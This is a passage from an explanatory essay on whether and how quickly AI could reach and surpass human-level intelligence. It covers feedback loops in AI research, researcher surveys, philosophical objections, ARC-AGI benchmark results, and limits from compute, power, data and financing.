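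The dispute is about how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in which a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same factor.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are a poor guide to how ideas will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms had improved training efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. A researcher who tested an idea on a small model might therefore miss most of its benefit. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a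 large automated workforce might learn to do this much better.

Another explanation for Gundlach's result is that companies expected their computing power to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked best on large computers. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms and find them. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the prices of research labour and computing power to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

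A shortage of ideas in one part of the work could slow the loop too. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows when the less-improved part holds it back.

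Better AI brings in more revenue, which companies can use to buy more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it means the stock of chips is unlikely to stay fixed.

### AI in AI research in 2026

AI systems now do a large share of the work in the companies that build them. Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves, as in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, or from workers estimating their own productivity. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. collect the main figures.

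| Measure | Change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | About 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, about itself |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself |
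| How often Claude models beat human researchers at research decisions | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for one tested in April 2026 | Anthropic, about its own model |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding models | A hundredfold rise in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI, about itself |
| Effect of AI on technical workers' productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR |

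OpenAI also reported how much its researchers spend on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. By late August, the median researcher was using about $600 worth a day, up from almost nothing in February. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced OpenAI's chart, noticed a steep rise in late July. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

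These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but they don't directly measure how much faster AI is improving. Eight times as much code may contain much less than eight times as many good ideas. Anthropic's 26% figure also depends on ratings by its own models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. This is also a self-assessment, but it is evidence that research results have not grown as much as AI-written code.

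Other evidence shows more directly what the systems can do. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conferences. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

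Cunningham and colleagues have made the most useful attempt to turn such evidence into a test of the feedback loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
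- the effect of better algorithms on AI ability, which they put at about 6.5
- the effect of greater AI ability on research effort, which nobody has measured well

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. To reach the 15% threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

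On this calculation, the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. The real effect was probably below 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains and because labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each extra point seems to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because they calculated the return to research from data that mostly predate the recent growth in coding agents. If the true return is 1.5, the threshold falls to about 10%.

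Chan and colleagues are more worried about an explosion, but they agree that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold. They think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their estimate of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months begins only after machines have taken over all AI research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop while people still do much of the work. The important unknown is how quickly AI's effect on research will grow between now and full automation.

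The threshold needn't coincide with human-level intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a balance between the productivity each improvement adds and the increasing difficulty of the next one. A machine less capable than people in most fields could cross the threshold if it were good enough at AI research, while one as clever as any scientist might not if ideas had become very hard to find. The paper also points out that existing tests don't show how a better AI researcher affects the productivity of later AI development, which is why the third number in the calculation is so uncertain.

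One reason for caution is that AI agents may be finding mostly easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but its early speed is a poor guide to how much of the tree it will pick. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

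Chalmers's worry that machines might improve only at programming is also unresolved. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in work that machines can check themselves, such as mathematics and software, than in everything people do. Machines might then far surpass people in those fields while improving slowly elsewhere. But an advanced system might discover how to learn from much less experience, which could spread the gains to other fields.

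### What surveyed researchers expect

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely the feedback argument was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In each round, roughly half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance.

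Researchers gave lower odds when the same surveys asked what would happen soon after HLMI. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of HLMI. In 2016, the median respondent also gave a 20% chance that the worldwide rate of technological improvement would increase explosively in those two years. Both sets of answers can be reasonable because the questions differ. A respondent might find the argument plausible but expect the loop to take five years instead of two, or expect much faster progress that doesn't make machines vastly better at everything.

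Müller and Bostrom had found a similar pattern a few years earlier, when they asked how long it would take to get from human-level machines to superintelligence. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among the most cited AI researchers in their sample, the medians were 5% and 50%.

All these surveys predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so the respondents had very little experience of AI doing AI research. In August 2025, METR published a small study of forecasts by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2029, effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast as before. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%.

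## Arguments that machines cannot get there

Some people argue that machines can't match human intelligence, which would also mean they can't surpass it. A few argue that no computer could do it, whatever program it ran. Many more think only that present methods won't be enough, which doesn't rule out someone finding better ones soon.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), tried to show that the mind is not a machine by using a theorem that Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system can't prove it.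 The argument then goes:

1. Suppose a program could do all the mathematics that people can. The statements it could prove would be the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the program can't, which contradicts the supposition.

Critics usually deny the third step. Gödel's reasoning establishes that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. To outdo the program, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F would describe all of human mathematical ability, and would probably be far too long for anyone to check for contradictions. Good mathematicians have also trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

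Turing had also replied, in 1950, that a person might outdo one particular machine in this way but nobody could outdo all machines at once, since another machine could prove the statement that the first could not. The theorem also doesn't limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do. Even if the argument worked, a machine that failed to recognise a few peculiar truths of arithmetic could still do almost any job.

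### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts, but that most human skill doesn't work this way. An experienced driver sees that a child is about to run into the road without consulting a rule. If a programmer tries to write the skill down as rules, each rule needs further rules about when to apply it, without end.

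Today the first premise is the easiest to deny, because nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. Dreyfus was largely right about the hand-written programs of his day, but he inferred too quickly that machines would do a task badly unless they did it the way people do. In 1965 he pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess. The program MacHack beat him two years later, and Deep Blue later beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

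Dreyfus later accepted that his original objection did not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. Some AI researchers still hold a version of this view. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of AI research, argues in its chapter on embodiment that an agent can't learn how to act from text or video alone, because common sense comes only from interaction. But the chapter also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that perform at human level.

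### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes the book prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer also handles symbols only by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough to produce understanding.

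Many critics think the man is like one component of a computer, and that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. His critics replied that the man would then be running a second system in his head, whose knowledge he would not share.

Philosophers have argued about Searle's Chinese room for over forty years, but forecasts of when HLMI will arrive don't depend on who is right. HLMI requires only performance, and Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect HLMI by 2030.

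### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument that they first made at book length in 2022. They are materialists, so they don't think the mind is anything beyond the physical world. Their argument has three premises:

1. A computer can reproduce a behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces it.
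2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in a changing natural and social environment.
3. People can't build adequate models of such systems.

Landgrebe and Smith support the third premise with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average across many players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has a good round for every bad one, and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so he loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, a few very lucky players have raised the average fortune to about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of his stake left.

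Machine learning relies on a similar kind of regularity. Its guarantees depend on the assumption that the situations a system meets come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in the future.

The usual reply is that brains are physical and computers can simulate any physical system, a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture and that, even if it is true, a simulation would require the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 particles. Their answer is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but nobody needs to do that. Chalmers's argument from brain simulation requires only enough detail to reproduce what the brain does, and developers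 who train networks don't model the brain at all.

A better reply is that a system may succeed even if nothing guarantees that it will. People also learn from a limited past and then face situations unlike anything in it, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to them. They therefore need a reason other than the world's unpredictability to conclude that no artificial system could do the same.

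### A proof about learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has to find a program, below some maximum length, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone has a source of questions and answers and must tell which of two cases holds: either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better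 than guessing. Complexity theorists have shown that this problem is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, she could run it on the questions and answers and check whether the program it produced beat guessing. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so she can't have such a method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in the last step. The proof requires Ingenia's method to work on examples from almost any source, but she needs it to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, which neural networks learned to do years ago.

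To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that help a learner with some kinds of data. According to a notice on the website Neerlandistiek (2024) for a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but every real network has built-in assumptions. Children have them too, thanks to evolution, and they acquire human cognition within twenty years. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, so the question remains open.

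### Doubts about present methods

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers were arguing that current methods would fall short of human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) lists published arguments for this view, and defines current methods as those that need no "qualitatively new ideas". That definition makes the claim hard to test, because people can disagree about whether a successful system relied on a new idea.

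In the AAAI report's survey of 475 respondents, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About 20% of the respondents were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

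The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% answered those on embodiment, and 36% answered those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*. People with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to choose that topic.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the survey question as being about whether neural networks alone will be enough, but the question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", which could include much more than neural networks. "Scaling up" also leaves out any new idea that researchers might add, so a respondent could choose "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

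### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that text contains too little information about the world. In talks in 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children born blind still develop normal minds, as Bostrom pointed out to Jenkins.

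LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a chance e of putting the answer permanently off course, an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for a thousand words and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the model can never repair a mistake. Newer models often notice an error and go back to fix it, although early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still listed recovery from basic errors in long tasks as a weakness.

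One of LeCun's predictions failed quickly. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he predicted that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about two years, ordinary chatbots were correctly answering questions about such cases. His broader claim, that machines need to learn from the physical world to act well in it, has held up better, since robots still lag far behind chatbots.

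### Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable when a situation differs from their training data, and that more data won't fix this. He wants developers to combine networks with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Many researchers also think symbolic AI is needed. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic.

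Marcus's article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and was wrong as a forecast of stagnation. Two months later he made more careful predictions, writing that by 2029 AI would still not be able to follow a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, or translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The prediction about proofs now looks the most doubtful, while the one about cooking looks safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems.

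His complaint about reliability still has a good deal of support. The 2025 AAAI report described most scientists as pessimistic about soon solving the problem of AI systems stating falsehoods. Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models are very effective in software engineering, but only if people carefully review the output.

### Chollet's puzzles

High test scores don't settle these disputes if models have already seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, in which OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct programs.

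The AI researcher François Chollet designed his tests so that memorisation would not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because a developer with enough data can train a system to be skilled at any particular task. His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

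ARC-AGI-3 consists of video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game gets harder from level to level. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns only a quarter of the credit for a level.

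| Test | At or soon after launch | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, winner of the 2020 competition | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Single digits; 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The early competition entries had much less computing power than the recent models, so the table compares computing power as well as ideas. The competition and launch results, apart from the single-digit scores, come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores for Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

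Chollet was right to expect that training ever larger language models would not solve ARC-AGI-1. Models that answer immediately still did poorly on it in March 2026. The breakthrough came from models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. But developers built these by extending language models rather than replacing them.

The foundation suspects that models also did well on the first two tests because developers had trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours, in which green is 3 and magenta is 6, although nobody had told it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore keeps 110 games private and tries to make each one different from the others.

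### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The leading models still scored close to zero some weeks after ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra scored far higher in September.

Astra's two scores come from two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how they differ. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed older parts of a long session so that Astra could keep using them.

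| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made much more difference than extra reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported something similar for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses made for the test.

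The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% better indicates what people can get Astra to do. News reports often compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its reasoning doesn't count as an action, but it was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, while human testers received about $13 a game before bonuses.

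Astra's notes are also relevant to Marcus's argument. Astra invented a compact, code-like notation for the objects and rules of each game, and in a separate test where ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. Marcus can fairly count this as symbolic reasoning, but the network produced the symbols without engineers building them in.

The result is harder to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They expect tests on new, hidden material to show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training, but Astra coped with dozens of unfamiliar games. They could answer that a game with fixed rules isn't a complex system. ARC Prize says the games are closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't call Astra AGI.

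Most systems remain far below Astra's level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where programs must run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours. The paper attributes the shortfall more to perception than to planning, although the designers meant the games to test reasoning.

### Learning after training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after developers release it. The model can use what is in the current session, but it doesn't build up skill over months as a new employee does. The AAAI panel listed the inability to learn continuously among the main shortcomings of current systems, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a human-like memory for events.

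In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AGI was close, mainly because models don't learn from practice as people do. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work.

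Astra's scores cast some doubt on the comparison, since a model that keeps its reasoning and a compressed record of its session can evidently learn a new game very well without changing its weights. Developers might be able to extend the same technique to longer jobs. But a person can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about twenty minutes, while an accountant may still be learning how a client's business works after three years.

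## What could make progress stall

Someone can accept that machines could match human intelligence and still expect something to stop progress before they do. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that kept superintelligence from arriving, his conclusion that it will arrive "absent defeaters" would be trivially true.

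Chalmers divides defeaters, the things that could prevent progress, into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters, which he thinks are the most likely, are cases where people could build the machines but don't want to, or where somebody stops them. Either kind could also arise after machines reach human-level intelligence. For instance, designers might make machines that are smarter than people but unwilling to build their successors.

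A stall is a long halt or a marked slowing, which is different from a delay. If a factory fire sets chipmakers back six months, later milestones slip by about six months at most. But if growth in computing power halves and stays at that lower rate, each later milestone slips further than the one before.

Disasters could slow or stop progress. Chalmers could not rule out a global war that would end technological progress altogether. A smaller war could still slow AI considerably, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A blockade of Taiwan might cut off most new supply for years, but the chips already in data centres would keep running, and researchers could keep improving algorithms.

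### Diminishing returns to scale

Bostrom allowed in 2000 that AI research might become harder once researchers had picked the low-hanging fruit. For one part of the work, training larger models on more text, they have since measured how quickly the returns shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

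L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides computation optimally between N and D, using ten times as much cuts the rest of the loss by about 30%. Another 30% cut requires another tenfold increase.

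Returns to scale have therefore been diminishing, and progress was steady because developers kept multiplying their inputs. The returns look better when measured by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But on either measure, each further step of the same size requires multiplying computing power by the same factor again. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth ends, progress should slow unless better algorithms make up the difference.

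### Chips and memory

The best-known study of how long the growth could last is *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024). It examined whether electricity, chip manufacturing, data or latency (the unavoidable delay as signals move between chips at each step of training) would prevent training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. That rate is faster than the spread of mobile phones in the 1980s or the growth of genome sequencing around 2010. The study concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. A later Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends could continue until then.

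The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That leaves a factor of 400:

- at fourfold growth a year, log 400 ÷ log 4 ≈ 4.3 years, which is late 2029
- at 2.5-fold growth a year, log 400 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 6.5 years, which is early 2032

Epoch AI estimates that the new AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so slower growth in the future is worth considering. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

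Leading AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with a quarter and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 each year, and they would be using all of it in about three years. They would reach the limit sooner, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up their chips. After that, developers could grow only as fast as chip production. Annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that a large acceleration in production would require "dramatic economic changes".

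Memory may limit the production of AI chips more than processors do. A language model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory for each one. One read can serve many users, but the processors still often sit idle waiting for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which made up 63% of their component costs in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Sevilla and colleagues had already identified this memory, and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, as limits on chip output.

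Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for their output is growing roughly tenfold. These figures are very uncertain, and its estimate of capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending mostly on how much text users send with each request. Some customers have already felt a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages.

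A shortage of this kind would raise prices and push many people towards smaller models. It could also slow research if companies moved chips from experiments to customers. But customers' payments help fund more chips, and companies are getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So growth would probably slow and prices rise, but the data don't suggest a halt.

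### Electricity

AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The harder problem for training is getting enough power to one place. Epoch AI has listed Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre, at about 1.1 gigawatts.

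In a joint white paper with the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Sevilla and colleagues had expected that one locality could supply only 1 to 5 gigawatts by then, The Decoder reported. Most of the forecast range exceeds that supply, so on these figures a developer who trains everything in one place could run short of power before the end of the decade.

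Developers could instead train one model across several sites in different regions. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that such a network could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, which covers the whole forecast. The sites must exchange weight updates during training, so they need very fast connections. Running finished models is easier to spread across sites because most users' requests are independent of each other.

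The need for electricity seems likely to slow growth and raise costs. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, but people know how to build them.

### Training data

Training text could also run short, because developers can't readily increase the amount that people have written. Epoch AI's *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

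A rough calculation gives a date in the middle of that range. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best use of extra computation is to increase the size of the model and the amount of text at about the same rate. The text should then grow as the square root of the computation:

- fivefold growth in computation a year means √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text a year
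- 20-fold growth in text takes log 20 ÷ log 2.2 ≈ 3.7 years
- July 2024 plus 3.7 years is early 2028

Developers already have partial substitutes for human-written text. One is synthetic data, which one model writes to train others. Often a strong model works through problems step by step, the developer keeps the good solutions, and a smaller model learns from them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of a model was trained on the previous one's output, the models gradually forgot rare cases and then produced nonsense. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the collapse didn't happen when the synthetic text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it.

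Another substitute for human text is reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts. Developers already use it in mathematics and coding. It needs a way to check the answers, but no human text to imitate. Running out of text would therefore probably slow progress most in fields where people have written little and nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Money

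AI companies' spending on computing and infrastructure is growing much faster than their income. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold.

If its spending quadruples every year, Anthropic will be spending about $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. Analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest a combined $1.2 trillion in 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. So this growth almost certainly has to slow before the end of the decade, unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

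The cloud companies' finances are also strained. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. On those trends, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use their reserves. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion from investors, and Amazon had sold bonds.

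The analysts project that spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay nearly flat until 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown in the growth of computing capacity. With a flat budget, capacity grows only as chips get cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, new capacity would grow by about 30% a year instead of 150%.

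But these analysts have a poor recent record. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026, using figures compiled by Reuters). Flat forecasts several years ahead may mean only that analysts don't want to guess. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

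Investment could fall faster than any other input, because investors can change their minds in a week, while a power station runs for decades once built. *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth could depart from its trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

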